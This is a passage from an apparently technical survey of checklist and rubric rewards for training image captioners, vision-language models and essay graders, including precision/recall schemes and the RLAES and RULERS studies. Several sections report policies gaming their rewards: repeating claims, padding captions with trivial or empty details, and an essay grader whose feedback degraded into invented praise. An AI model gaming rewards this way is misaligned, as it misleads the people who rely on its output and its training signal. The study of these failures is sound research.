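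| Reward | Groups with any variation | Answer found in top three |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | not applicable | 71.9% |
| Binary | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search score only | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search score plus expert criteria | 43.9–44.6% | 73.6–74.0% |

Grading the search results provided most of the extra signal, and the expert criteria added only about three points. But the graded search score alone did no better than leaving the question unchanged, and adding the criteria improved results by about two points. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a reward has to vary within a group and also favor better outputs. The same presumably applies to interpretations, since irrelevant propositions can also break ties.

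### Adding a final-answer reward and a veto

Some tasks have a final answer that can be compared with a stored one as well as reasoning worth checking. *V-Rubrics* combines the two in a single reward:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{ans}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{items}}$$

$R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 if a model judges the final answer equivalent to the stored one and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{items}}$ is the weighted share of positive items that the answer satisfies. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the items from the image, the question and the reference answer, gave positive items weights from 1 to 5, and labelled likely mistakes as "pitfalls". An answer loses both kinds of credit if the checker confirms that it contains a pitfall.

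Suppose the question about the office picture were "Does the plant stand for a worker, a company or a family?" The rollout that gives no cause would get 0.5 for choosing the worker and half of 5/7 for the items, or 0.86 in total. The rollout that gives loneliness as the cause also chooses the worker, but it would get 0 if the loneliness proposition were a pitfall.

Tian and colleagues also tried a more elaborate version that standardizes each item's verdicts across the 12 rollouts before weighting and adding them. This gives rare successes more influence. An item that only one rollout in 12 satisfies gives that rollout a standardized score of +3.32, while an item that half of them satisfy gives each of those +1. A minor item of weight 1 can therefore outweigh a central item of weight 3. This is useful if the rare success is an insight, but not if it is a stray remark about the folders.

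In this version, the credit for an item also applies only to the words up to the end of the sentence that supports the verdict. If a rollout identifies the worker in its first sentence and then describes the lighting at length, the words about the lighting get no credit for identifying the worker.

The table shows average scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy, Qwen3-VL-8B. Tian and colleagues first trained it to imitate worked answers, then applied reinforcement learning.

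| Version of the policy | Four tests of general and academic knowledge | Seven tests of visual mathematics, charts and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.63 | 58.56 |
| After imitation | 64.93 | 58.45 |
| Final-answer reward only | 66.25 | 61.94 |
| Final answer plus items, summed | 67.74 | not reported |
| Final answer plus items, standardized separately | 68.04 | 62.45 |

Adding the items raised scores on the knowledge tests by 1.5 points, and the elaborate version added another 0.3. On the other seven tests, the full method gained only half a point over the final-answer reward. The imitation stage had made the model worse at the knowledge tests, so most of the later improvement on them only recovered what it had lost. The versions with and without items also used different batch sizes, which could account for some of the difference. Tian and colleagues do not report a run without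 the veto, so its contribution is unknown. All these tests have known answers, so they can't show whether the items would improve interpretations that have no known answer.

### Sending some propositions to a program

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, divide the items on a list into those that a program can check and those that need judgement. For an item such as the time shown on a clock, a language model copies the time from the policy's answer, and a program compares it with the stored value. The language model never sees the stored value, so it cannot copy that instead. For items that need judgement, the language model compares the answer with a written reference and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

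The program can handle text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, and points or boxes in an image. Yu and colleagues forbid having the model decide whether a complex statement is true and then having the program check that the model wrote "true". The program would then be checking the model's opinion rather than verifying the statement itself.

A program could check about 61% of the items in the checker's training data. The share would be much lower for interpretations. None of the six propositions about the office picture requires an exact value, though the one about tone could if the policy had to choose from a fixed list of moods.

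Their reward also treats each item as either essential or additional. An answer that fails one essential item, or gets only partial credit on two, gets a reward of 0. Any other answer gets the weighted sum. If the propositions about the worker and overwork were both essential, the rollout that gave no cause would get 0, as it does under the all-or-nothing rule. Giving 0 in these cases brings back some of the ties that partial credit was meant to remove.

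They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three collections of visual questions and averaged its scores on 15 tests. The untrained model scored 73.5.

| Training data | Final-answer reward only | With items |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The paper's text describes the gain on OpenMMR as the smallest, but in these results it is the largest. For each run, Yu and colleagues picked the saved version with the best average on the same 15 tests. This probably raises all the scores somewhat, but they did it for both methods.

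They tested the program's contribution separately, on the checker but not in training. Without the program, the checker was just as accurate on ordinary answers, at about 95%, but its false-positive rate rose from 11.5% to 15.1% on responses with no final answer and from 18.0% to 21.2% on responses written to fool it.

### Probabilities instead of yes or no

A yes-or-no verdict hides how close the decision was. Before a language model writes "yes" or "no", it computes a probability for each word, and a program can use these probabilities as the score:

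$$v = \frac{P_{\text{yes}}}{P_{\text{yes}} + P_{\text{no}}}$$

*AlphaGRPO* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train an image generator. A language model turns each request into questions about content and visual quality, and a checker answers them from the generated image. The reward is the geometric mean of the two average scores, $\sqrt{\bar v_{\text{content}} \cdot \bar v_{\text{quality}}}$. An image that scores 0.9 on content and 0.4 on quality gets 0.60, compared with 0.65 under an ordinary mean, so a strong score on one makes up less for a weak score on the other.

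Their argument against overall scores begins with a small pilot study of two images generated for the request "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it". Only one showed the tree hiding part of the bench. When a model rated each image as a whole, both got 0.848. When the same model answered "Does the tree partially hide the bench?", its probability of yes was 0.914 for the correct image and 0.592 for the wrong one.

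This single pair of images illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. It is also better evidence for using probabilities than for using questions. Both probabilities are above one half, so a yes-or-no verdict would have been "yes" for both images, and they would have tied again.

In training, the advantage of probabilities was smaller. When Huang and colleagues used them instead of yes-or-no verdicts on the same questions, GenEval rose from 84.0 to 85.1. On TIIF-Bench, another test of following descriptions, the score rose from 78.9 to 79.5 for long prompts but fell from 79.0 to 78.9 for short ones. Training with the overall score lowered GenEval from its starting value of 84.0 to 81.7. Together with Liu and colleagues' results, this suggests that giving credit for each item matters more than knowing how confident the checker was about it.

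Probabilities help most when the checker is weak. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, judge groups of answers for which the correct verdicts were known. They counted how often the rewards ranked a whole group correctly, meaning that an answer satisfying more criteria always got more reward. Yes-or-no verdicts gave the correct ranking for 31.4% of groups, probabilities for 74.6%, and log-odds (the logarithm of $P_{\text{yes}}/P_{\text{no}}$) for 75.3%. If every verdict were correct, yes or no would be enough to rank every group correctly. Probabilities help because a wrong verdict is often a close call, and a probability near one half distorts the reward less than a wrong yes or no. A stronger checker makes fewer mistakes, so it should gain less.

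When the checker returns probabilities, however, propositions with equal weights can affect the reward unequally. Suppose it gives "the plant is wilted" a probability of 0.95 when the answer says so and 0.05 when it does not, but gives "the tone is sombre" 0.65 and 0.45. The plant proposition then changes the reward by 0.90 and the tone proposition by 0.20, although both have weight 1. Propositions about visible facts are likely to have more influence because they are easier to check with confidence than propositions about tone or meaning.

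Fan and colleagues had more success capping how far any one criterion can separate two answers than rescaling each criterion so that satisfying it always adds the same amount. With log-odds, rescaling based on the correct verdicts reduced the share of groups in the right order from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because enlarging a small difference also enlarges the noise around it.

Probabilities also break ties that should remain. If four rollouts give the same interpretation in slightly different words, yes-or-no verdicts will probably give them equal rewards and leave the policy unchanged. Their average probabilities might be 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, and GRPO's normalization would amplify that 0.01 gap as if it were a real difference in quality. Rounding the average to the nearest 0.05 before computing the advantages would prevent this update, but it would also erase some small differences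 that are real.

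## Splitting the model's answer as well as the reference

Even a perfectly accurate checker judges only the propositions in its list. A rollout could include everything in the reference interpretation of the office picture, add that a cat is asleep on the keyboard, and still get the full reward. False propositions penalise some inventions, but only those that the writing model has already put in the list. A list taken from the reference therefore measures coverage, the share of the reference that appears in the answer, and most false additions don't lower the reward.

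The remedy is to split the policy's answer into claims too and have a model check each one against the picture. Researchers have mostly tried this on captions, which describe a picture or video in detail without interpreting it. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (*BalCapRL*, 2026) and Tang, Wang and colleagues (*CCCaption*, 2026) trained models to caption images, and Gao and colleagues trained one to caption videos.

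### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose an answer makes $n$ claims, of which $c$ are correct, and covers $h$ of the $m$ points in the reference. Then

$$P = \frac{c}{n}, \qquad R = \frac{h}{m}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision $P$ is the share of the answer's claims that are true, and recall $R$ is the share of the reference that the answer covers. F1 is their harmonic mean, so it is low whenever either is low.

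Suppose a longer description of the office picture yields ten reference points, and a rollout makes eight claims. Five are true and cover reference points: the plant is wilted, its leaves are brown, it stands on a desk, a stack of folders is beside it, and the chair is empty. A sixth, that the pot is clay, is true but missing from the reference. The last two, that a clock shows midnight and that a coat hangs on the chair, are false. Precision is 6/8, recall is 5/10, and F1 is 0.60.

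The table compares this rollout with a longer and a shorter one. The longer one adds ten guesses, two of which are true and cover further reference points.

| Answer | Correct claims | Points covered | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 of 8 | 5 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Original plus ten guesses | 8 of 18 | 7 of 10 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| "The plant is wilted" and nothing else | 1 of 1 | 1 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

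A policy rewarded only for recall would learn to keep guessing, because a wrong guess doesn't lower the reward and a lucky one covers another point in the reference. Rewarding only precision would instead teach it to make one safe claim and stop.

### Who splits the answer and who checks it

The three projects divide the work differently.

| | Ye and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
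|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the answer | GPT-4o-mini | at most five claims per caption | Qwen3-VL-235B, into ten types |
| Checking the claims | GPT-4o-mini, yes or no | Qwen3-VL-2B, a score from 0 to 1 | Qwen3-VL-235B: supported, conflicting or uncertain |
| Standard for recall | caption by GPT-5-mini | about ten questions per image, by four models | caption by Gemini 3.0 Pro |
| Measuring recall | GPT-4o-mini marks each reference claim as covered or not | a model answers the questions from the caption alone | one-to-one matching of claims within each type |

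In all three, models wrote the standard that recall was measured against, so a high score means agreement with another model, not with a person. Tang and colleagues chose questions over reference captions because people's captions are often incomplete and sometimes wrong. Their method doesn't need to match claims, because a caption covers a point if a reader can use the caption to answer the question about that point.

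Their checker is weaker than the other two. It is Qwen3-VL-2B, the same model they trained as the policy, so a copy of the untrained policy checks the policy's claims. It may well miss the mistakes the policy tends to make, although judging one short claim is easier than writing a caption. The limit of five claims also suggests that much of a long caption goes unchecked.

Larger checkers make mistakes too. Jain and colleagues examined captions from CapMAS, which splits a caption into claims, checks each one against the image and rewrites the caption from those that pass. On average, 7.0 of the 29.3 claims in the final captions were still false. They also cite a finding that language models acting as judges accept about 96% of valid outputs but reject fewer than 25% of invalid ones. A checker that lenient would score the rollout with a precision of 0.75 at about 0.91 and a perfect one at 0.96,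 reducing the difference between them from 0.25 to about 0.05.

For visible facts, though, a cheap checker may be good enough. When Ye and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with the much stronger GPT-5.4 as the checker, their 3-billion-parameter policy still scored 50.8 on DCScore, a test that compares a caption's claims with a human reference. Their 7-billion-parameter policy gained 0.8 points on DCScore and more on other tests.

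### Matching claims and counting repeats

A policy can inflate plain precision by repeating itself. If the rollout above also included the claim that the plant "has withered", it would have seven correct claims out of nine, and its precision would rise from 0.75 to 0.78. Ye and colleagues don't match claims one to one, so they guard against this mainly with a separate score for writing quality, which penalises repetition.

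Gao and colleagues deal with repeats in the matching. After checking the policy's claims against the video, a model pairs the supported ones with reference claims of the same type, and no claim can belong to two pairs. A paired claim gets full credit. A supported claim without a partner, such as the one about the clay pot, gets half. With $h$ now the number of pairs, precision and recall become

$$P' = \frac{h + 0.5\,(c-h)}{n}, \qquad R' = \frac{h + 0.5\,u}{m + 0.5\,u}, \qquad u = \min(c-h,\; m-h).$$

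They calculate these within each type and then take a weighted average over the types. If all the claims in the example were of one type, $P'$ would be 5.5/8, or 0.69, and $R'$ would be 5.5/10.5, or 0.52. The limit on $u$ stops a policy from raising its recall indefinitely by adding true but trivial details, as theirs did in experiments without the limit.

### Combining the two scores

None of the three projects uses F1 as its reward. Gao and colleagues use $0.7P' + 0.3R'$, and subtract up to 0.2 for captions with more than 1.5 times as many claims as the reference. The example rollout gets 0.64, and repeating that the plant has withered would lower its reward to 0.63, so the matching works as intended. But the one-claim answer gets 0.73, because a weighted average, unlike F1, lets perfect precision make up for very low recall. The formula favours answers with fewer claims, though a policy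 that starts out writing long captions may never sample one this short.

Tang and colleagues give correctness a weight of 0.95 and completeness only 0.05, which they explain by saying that false claims are rare. Their reasoning is presumably that a score that is nearly the same for every rollout needs a large weight to affect the advantages.

Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by normalizing each score separately. Ordinary GRPO adds the scores first, so a rollout with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 gets the same advantage as one with 0.6 on both. Whichever score varies more within the group also has more influence on the sum. Their method instead calculates an advantage for each score and adds the advantages:

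$$A = w_P\,\frac{P-\mu_P}{\sigma_P} + w_R\,\frac{R-\mu_R}{\sigma_R} + w_L\,\frac{L-\mu_L}{\sigma_L}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each score within the group, and $L$ is the writing score, which averages a model's ratings for clarity, fluency and coherence. In the main experiments $w_P$ was 0.1 and the other two weights were 0.3. A caption gets no writing score if it is less than half or more than twice as long as the reference.

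In a comparison with equal weights, the 3-billion-parameter policy scored 52.0 on DCScore with the separate normalization and 38.0 without it, which is below the untrained model's 43.3.

### What the two rewards contribute

With the full rewards, all three policies improved on most measures. Ye and colleagues' smaller Qwen model improved from 43.3 to 50.8 on DCScore and from 70.0 to 75.0 on CaptionQA, which tests whether a model can answer questions about an image from its caption. Tang and colleagues' policy improved from 50.1 to 52.8 on a similar measure of completeness, averaged over nine tests, but only from 70.2 to 70.6 on correctness. Gao and colleagues first trained their model to imitate captions by Gemini 3.0 Pro. Reinforcement learning then raised its F1 on DREAM-1K, a video captioning test, from 34.7 to 41.4.

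Each project also trained versions without one of the two rewards.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Precision reward only | Recall reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues: DCScore | 43.3 | 51.8 | 41.2 | 52.0 |
| Tang and colleagues: completeness on OCRBench | 50.2 | 40.5 | 47.9 | 55.3 |
| Tang and colleagues: correctness on OCRBench | 82.3 | 83.6 | 81.9 | 83.1 |
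| Gao and colleagues: precision on DREAM-1K | 31.4 | 43.1 | 36.4 | 48.2 |
| Gao and colleagues: recall on DREAM-1K | 38.8 | 34.6 | 39.9 | 36.3 |

Rewarding only precision made answers less complete in two of the projects. Tang and colleagues' policy lost almost ten points of completeness on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, perhaps because leaving text out is safer than misreading it. Gao and colleagues' policy lost four points of recall. Even their combined reward left recall below its starting point, as expected from a formula that favours saying less.

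The evidence that rewarding only recall produces false claims is weaker. Rewarding only recall lowered correctness by just 0.4 points on OCRBench and raised it by 1.3 on ChartQA, a test about charts. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, precision improved under the recall reward too. Oddly, their combined reward led to higher precision than the precision reward did, possibly because, as they define the versions, only the combined one includes the length penalty. They trained each version once, so some of the difference may also be chance.

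Ye and colleagues' result is the most surprising, because removing the recall reward lowered performance by only 0.2 points. (Their versions with one reward removed still used the writing score.) The minimum length probably provided much of the same benefit as the recall reward. When they removed the length rule but kept the recall reward, captions became more than a third shorter than the untrained model's, and DCScore fell to 39.0. The quality of the reference also mattered. With older captions by GPT-4V as the reference, DCScore was 46.8, five points lower than with no recall reward.

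Using F1 itself as a reward has given mixed results. Ye and colleagues cite a DCScore gain from 23.0 to 34.5 for the older LLaVA-1.5-7B when trained with FeedQuill, a 2025 method that also rewards claim precision and recall. Jain and colleagues trained the stronger Qwen2.5-VL-7B in FeedQuill's style, with a reward that added F1 to two similarity measures. Its F1 on their test stayed at about 0.682, although its captions became less than half as long. The older model had more room to improve, and the similarity measures may have diluted the F1 reward.

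### Where long captions go wrong

A false claim lowers precision by the same amount wherever it occurs in a caption, but errors are not spread evenly. Hu and colleagues studied captions that six models wrote for 198 images. A checker compared each caption with claims from a human description, marked each claim as supported, contradicted or missing, and quoted the relevant words. The researchers then divided each caption into four parts with roughly equal numbers of sentences. The table gives the averages over the six models, weighted by type of claim.

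| Part of the caption | Supported | Contradicted | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 53% | 37% | 10% |
| Second quarter | 45% | 47% | 7% |
| Third quarter | 43% | 47% | 10% |
| Last quarter | 33% | 39% | 28% |

Contradictions peak in the middle of an answer, where models move on from the main objects to finer details. At the end, models make fewer checkable claims and write more sentences like "the overall atmosphere is calm and pleasant". Most of the contradictions are real errors. Two volunteers compared 150 of the contradicted sentences with the images and found that 139 conflicted with them.

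Hu and colleagues then trained a model with a reward based on this pattern. It gives credit for supported claims, deducts half as much for contradicted ones, adds a bonus for supported details in the middle, and penalises vague sentences in the last quarter. Without weighting by type, supported content rose from 29% to 44% of the last quarter, and contradicted content fell from 30% to 24%. Simply giving more weight to later claims worked less well. With that reward, 29% of the last quarter was contradicted, probably because it encouraged the model to invent details there.

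This reward doesn't split the policy's answer, so it takes less compute than the other three. But it can catch a false claim only if the claim conflicts with something in the reference. For example, it would miss the claim about the cat on the keyboard unless the reference described the keyboard.

### From description to interpretation

Recall is fairly easy to apply to interpretation because it only requires comparing one text with another. Precision is harder, since the picture contains a plant, a desk and some folders, but nothing in it shows what they stand for.

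The captioning projects deal with this by excluding such claims. Ye and colleagues count a claim as correct only if it is true and a person could point to what it describes in the image. Their prompt lists emotions, intentions and judgements among the claims that fail. Gao and colleagues' checker may use only what is directly observable, without even common-sense inference, and must answer "uncertain" when in doubt.

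Suppose a rollout makes four correct claims about what is visible in the office picture and four that match the reference interpretation. Ye and colleagues' rule gives it a precision of 0.50, but would have given it 1.00 if it had stopped after the visible facts. The interpretation could still raise recall if the reference contained it. Under Gao and colleagues' rule it could not, because only claims that the checker has confirmed in the video can match the reference. Hu and colleagues' penalty for vague endings could have a similar effect, since an interpretation's conclusion often comes last. Training a policy with any of these rewards would probably make it interpret less.

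Allowing every claim about meaning would not solve the problem. When Ye and colleagues dropped the pointing rule, DCScore fell to 39.2 and the policy filled its captions with empty commentary. Its caption for a picture of three stone blocks ended with their "enduring beauty" and a sense of calm. Nothing in the image contradicts such remarks, so a checker has little basis for rejecting them. The same is true of most claims about symbols.

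For evaluation, Ye and colleagues use a looser rule that also accepts a claim if visible evidence justifies it. For example, a wedding dress and a veil justify "the person is a bride". The rule still excludes symbolism, and extending it to symbolism would be difficult. A checker could confirm that the chair is empty and the folders are piled high, but those facts fit both a company in decline and an exhausted worker.

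Checking claims about meaning against the reference interpretation instead would penalize rival readings more. An answer describing a company in decline would lose precision for each claim about the company, on top of the recall it already loses for leaving out the worker.

A more promising option is to exclude from the precision score any claim that the picture neither confirms nor contradicts. A rollout with four true visible claims, one false visible claim and three claims about meaning would then have a precision of 4/5 instead of 4/8. Since the policy could add claims about meaning without lowering its precision, the reward would also need to limit their number. None of these projects has tried this approach. It would penalise the cat on the keyboard without discouraging interpretation, but the reward would still rely entirely on the reference propositions to favour good interpretations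 over bad ones.

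## Essay grading with yes-or-no items

Essays have an advantage over pictures for this kind of training because people have already graded thousands of them. Research on essays covers three tasks that are easy to confuse, though a model may do one well and another badly. The first is predicting a human grade, which has a verifiable reward because a program can compare the prediction with the recorded grade, although that grade was itself someone's opinion. The second is writing feedback for the student, which has no such check because many different comments could help. The third is marking content against a list of expected points, such as whether a medical student's answer names the right treatment, and it is the closest of the three to checking an interpretation.

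### Training a model to grade and comment

In *Beyond Score Prediction*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present RLAES, a system in which a single model writes feedback on an essay and then grades it. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, sampling eight rollouts per essay. The essays came from ASAP, a collection of 12,978 essays that school students wrote on eight topics. Each essay has a human grade but no reference feedback for the model to imitate.

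The total reward is a score reward plus a feedback reward. If $s$ is the human grade, $\hat{s}$ the model's grade and $M$ the distance between the highest and lowest possible grades, the score reward is

$$r_{\text{score}} = -\frac{|s-\hat{s}|}{\alpha M}.$$

Jin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1. On the first topic's scale of 2 to 12, $M$ is 10 and $\alpha M$ is 1, so the penalty for a one-point error is 1. The penalty for the same error is 3.33 on a scale of 0 to 3 and 0.17 on a scale of 0 to 60. The largest possible error has a penalty of 10 on every scale.

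The feedback reward is the share of yes-or-no items that the feedback satisfies, so it can't exceed 1. Suppose a teacher gave an essay an 8 on the 2-to-12 scale. A rollout that predicts 8 and satisfies 10 of 21 items gets a total reward of 0.48, while one that predicts 9 and satisfies 20 items gets −1 + 0.95, or −0.05. On this scale and the shorter ones, better feedback can put one rollout ahead of another only when their grading errors are the same size, which should happen more often as the policy gets better at grading. On the two longest scales, 0 to 24 and 0 to 60, much better feedback can outweigh an extra error of a point or more.

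The 166 items are divided among the eight topics. The first topic has 21 items: seven on coverage, four on evidence, seven on faithfulness to the essay and three on safety. Examples include whether the feedback suggests revisions the student could act on and whether its quotations match the essay. The same items apply to every essay on a topic.

To write the items, Jin and colleagues first had a model extract teachers' comments from official ASAP materials outside the main data set. They kept 50 good examples, which a model rewrote and experts revised. One model then drafted the items and tested them on these examples. Five other models proposed changes until no acceptable proposals remained, and people made the final revisions.

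Running the checker on every rollout would have been slow, so a program turns it on only when needed. Every 30 training steps, the checker scores the feedback in the current batch. If the average score is below 0.83, the checker keeps scoring at every step until the average reaches 0.83. Otherwise it stays off until the next scheduled test, and the policy learns from the grade alone.

The checker ran in only 290 of the 6,075 steps, and about 202 of those runs were scheduled tests. Training took 156 hours, compared with an estimated 959 if the checker had run at every step. Jin and colleagues also tried running it every 21 steps regardless of feedback quality, which used almost the same number of checks. With this fixed schedule, the feedback satisfied 84.2% of the items on the first topic, compared with 86.7% with the adaptive rule. The difference is small, but the adaptive rule did better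 on 13 of the 21 items and worse on four.

### Good grades with bad feedback

RLAES agreed with the human grades at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.803. On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and an error of two points counts four times as much as an error of one. The best earlier method based on a large language model reached 0.798, and imitation training on the grades alone reached 0.784. A version of RLAES trained with only the score reward reached 0.802, so the feedback reward made no real difference to grading.

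Training the policy on the checklist made a large difference to its feedback. Two engineers compared feedback from different versions of the policy on 240 essays, with one engineer judging each pair. They looked for specific, helpful and valid comments instead of using the checklist, so the policy's training on the checklist didn't directly decide the result.

| Comparison | First preferred | Tie | Second preferred |
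|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards against the starting model | 65.4% | 12.9% | 21.7% |
| Starting model against score reward only | 89.2% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Both rewards against score reward only | 95.8% | 1.7% | 2.5% |

The 95.8% overstates what the checklist added, because training on the score alone had made the feedback much worse than the starting model's. The 65.4% is a better measure. The checklist scores are in the same order. The feedback satisfied 67.9% of the items after training with both rewards, 61.8% before training and 44.6% after training with the score reward only. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna satisfied 79.8% without this training, so the small trained model still had room to improve.

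On the first topic, the share of items satisfied by the score-only policy's feedback rose from 64.0% to 70.2%, then fell to 43.3% as the policy's grades became accurate. Jin and colleagues suggest that the policy initially used the feedback to work out a grade. Once it could predict the grade directly from the essay, nothing in the reward kept the feedback good.

One student wrote about a story in which a hibiscus that survives the winter mirrors an immigrant girl's resilience. The score-only policy praised the essay as "nuanced and emotionally resonant", credited the student with an analysis of family support that the essay did not contain, and suggested no revisions. The policy trained with both rewards suggested explaining why the author ended on the girl's decision to retake her driving test.

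Labelling carries a similar risk because its reward also does not depend on the text before the final letter. However, MetaphorStar's free-text scores kept rising with more training data.

Even with the checklist reward, some items improved far more than others. On the first topic, the share of feedback with usable revision suggestions rose from 2% to 100%. The share that quoted the essay accurately rose only from 37% to 42%, and the share that corrected language errors accurately rose from 42% to 48%. A policy can learn to include suggestions in every piece of feedback, but quoting accurately requires close attention to the particular essay.

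Jin and colleagues also tested the checklist on 136 pairs of feedback texts of similar length. GPT-5.5 agreed with the engineers' joint preference on 91.9% of pairs when it used the checklist and on 78.7% when it compared the two texts directly. Before discussing the pairs, the engineers had agreed with each other on 85.3%. This is good evidence for the checklist, though neither judge was a teacher and nobody tested whether the feedback helped students write better.

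### Turning a grading guide into a checklist

None of the remaining studies used reinforcement learning. In them, existing models scored texts that people had already graded, so the results show how good a checker might be, but not what a policy would learn from it.

A holistic rubric is a grading guide that describes each overall grade in a single paragraph covering argument, evidence, organization and language. A model may interpret that paragraph differently from one essay to the next. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) proposed RULERS, a method in which a model interprets the rubric only once, turning it into 20 checklist items. A program then reuses the list unchanged for every text.

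The scoring model gives each item 0 points if it is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present, so the items are not strictly yes-or-no. The model must also support its scores with quotations and identify the sentence each comes from. A program checks that the quoted words appear exactly in that sentence. This catches invented quotations, but it doesn't show that a real quotation supports the score, and a quotation can't prove that something is missing.

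The program then calculates the share of available points that each group of items earned. Five items scored 2, 2, 1, 0 and 2 would earn 7 of 10 points, or 0.70. A regression fitted to 200 human-graded texts then converts the group scores into a grade. This corrects for a model that is generally too strict or too lenient.

The table shows quadratic weighted kappa with GPT-4o-mini as the scoring model. CheckEval is an earlier method that uses checklist questions without verifying quotations. "Adjusted" means Hong and colleagues applied the same correction to CheckEval's final grades, using the same number of human-graded texts.

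| Texts | One overall grade | One overall grade, adjusted | CheckEval, adjusted | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.708 |
| Language learners' essays (DREsS) | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.328 | 0.529 |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.389 | 0.398 |
| Descriptions of data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.614 |

Part of RULERS's advantage comes from the adjustment, since it also improves a single overall grade. CheckEval's adjusted grades were about as accurate as adjusted overall grades, which suggests that splitting the rubric into questions is not enough by itself. RULERS also gives the regression a score for each group of items, rather than only a final grade as the other methods do, so the regression can estimate which groups mattered most to the human graders.

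Removing the quotations had a smaller effect, lowering agreement by 0.02 to 0.05 on all four sets of texts. On the school essays, agreement fell from 0.708 to 0.683, with a standard error of about 0.04 for the lower figure. The main benefit of the quotations may be to show people what the model based its verdict on.

### Extracting the components first

*AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) divides grading into two steps. One model call finds the parts of an answer that matter under the rubric and enters them in a fixed form. A second call uses the form, the rubric and the original answer to assign the grade.

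One rubric, for a science question, gives 3 points for a valid conclusion and two improvements to the experiment. The form records whether the conclusion is valid, as true or false, and counts the improvements to the design and to the validity of the results. Once the form is complete, the grade is almost a matter of arithmetic. On 258 answers, the model matched the human verdict on the conclusion 89.9% of the time, and its counts of design and validity improvements were exactly right in 71.7% and 89.5% of cases.

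| Task | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0.251 → 0.344 | 0.428 → 0.575 | 0.135 → 0.193 |
| Short answers in English | 0.540 → 0.629 | 0.422 → 0.490 | 0.354 → 0.447 |
| Short answers in science | 0.701 → 0.717 | 0.533 → 0.504 | 0.150 → 0.261 |
| Short answers in biology | 0.681 → 0.743 | 0.704 → 0.660 | 0.087 → 0.063 |

These figures are quadratic weighted kappas, first with direct grading and then with AutoSCORE. All three models improved on essays and on English answers, whose rubrics have several parts. In biology, where grading mostly means counting the correct points, both Llama models did worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a task gains little from the extra structure, while mistakes in the form carry over into the grade.

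GPT-4o's exact accuracy on essays fell from 0.280 to 0.269 in the paper's results, although the text reports a 26.9% rise. The extracted components brought the model's grades closer to the human grades but did not produce more exact matches.

Hong and colleagues also ran AutoSCORE on their larger set of school essays, with less encouraging results. With GPT-4o, agreement was 0.391, below the 0.443 for a single direct grade. With Llama-3.1-8B, agreement rose from 0.197 to 0.355, so the extra step may mainly help weaker models.

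### Overall grades and separate grades

Analytic marking grades qualities such as organization and grammar separately, but still on a scale. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five openly available models on holistic and analytic marking. The table gives average agreement for the best model, Llama-3.1-70B, under two prompts: one that named only the qualities and the scale, and one that included the full rubric.

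| Essays | Grades per essay | Short prompt | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | one overall | 0.533 | 0.601 |
| DREsS | three separate | 0.414 | 0.394 |
| ELLIPSE | six separate | 0.321 | 0.235 |

The model agreed with people more on overall grades than on separate ones. The number of grades may not be the only reason, because the three data sets also differ in their essays, graders and scales. Within each data set, the full rubric improved the overall grades but made the separate ones less accurate. Kucia and colleagues suspect that long descriptions of several qualities interfere with one another.

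Much of the disagreement between the model and human graders on ELLIPSE, a collection of language learners' essays, was over strictness. With the short prompt, the model's grammar grades were on average 1.04 points too low on a scale of 1 to 5, and agreement was only 0.203. Kucia and colleagues suggest that people forgive errors when the message is clear. GRPO would cancel a deduction applied equally to every rollout in a group, but a checker that is harsh about grammar probably deducts more from some answers than others. It would then train the policy to favour correct grammar over content.

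More detail in the rubric does not reliably improve overall grades either. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, had four models from 2024 grade 12,100 essays with a 375-word rubric, a 78-word summary of it or no rubric. For three models, either version was better than no rubric, but the full rubric was at most 0.01 better than the summary. The fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, became less accurate as the rubric became more detailed. RULERS also uses more text than a simple grading prompt, but it turns that text into separate decisions, which may explain why the extra detail helped.

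A checklist can help human graders agree too. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026), four physics instructors graded handwritten exam answers, first by giving each of six skills a broad grade from 0 to 3, then by using a checklist that awarded points for particular steps and results. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.88 to 0.94 overall and from 0.28 to 0.89 for answers of middling quality.

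Partial credit matters most for those middling answers. But Tang and colleagues used only ten answers in each round, and a different ten each time. Only three of the first ten were middling, so some of the improvement could have come from easier answers.

### Which qualities split well

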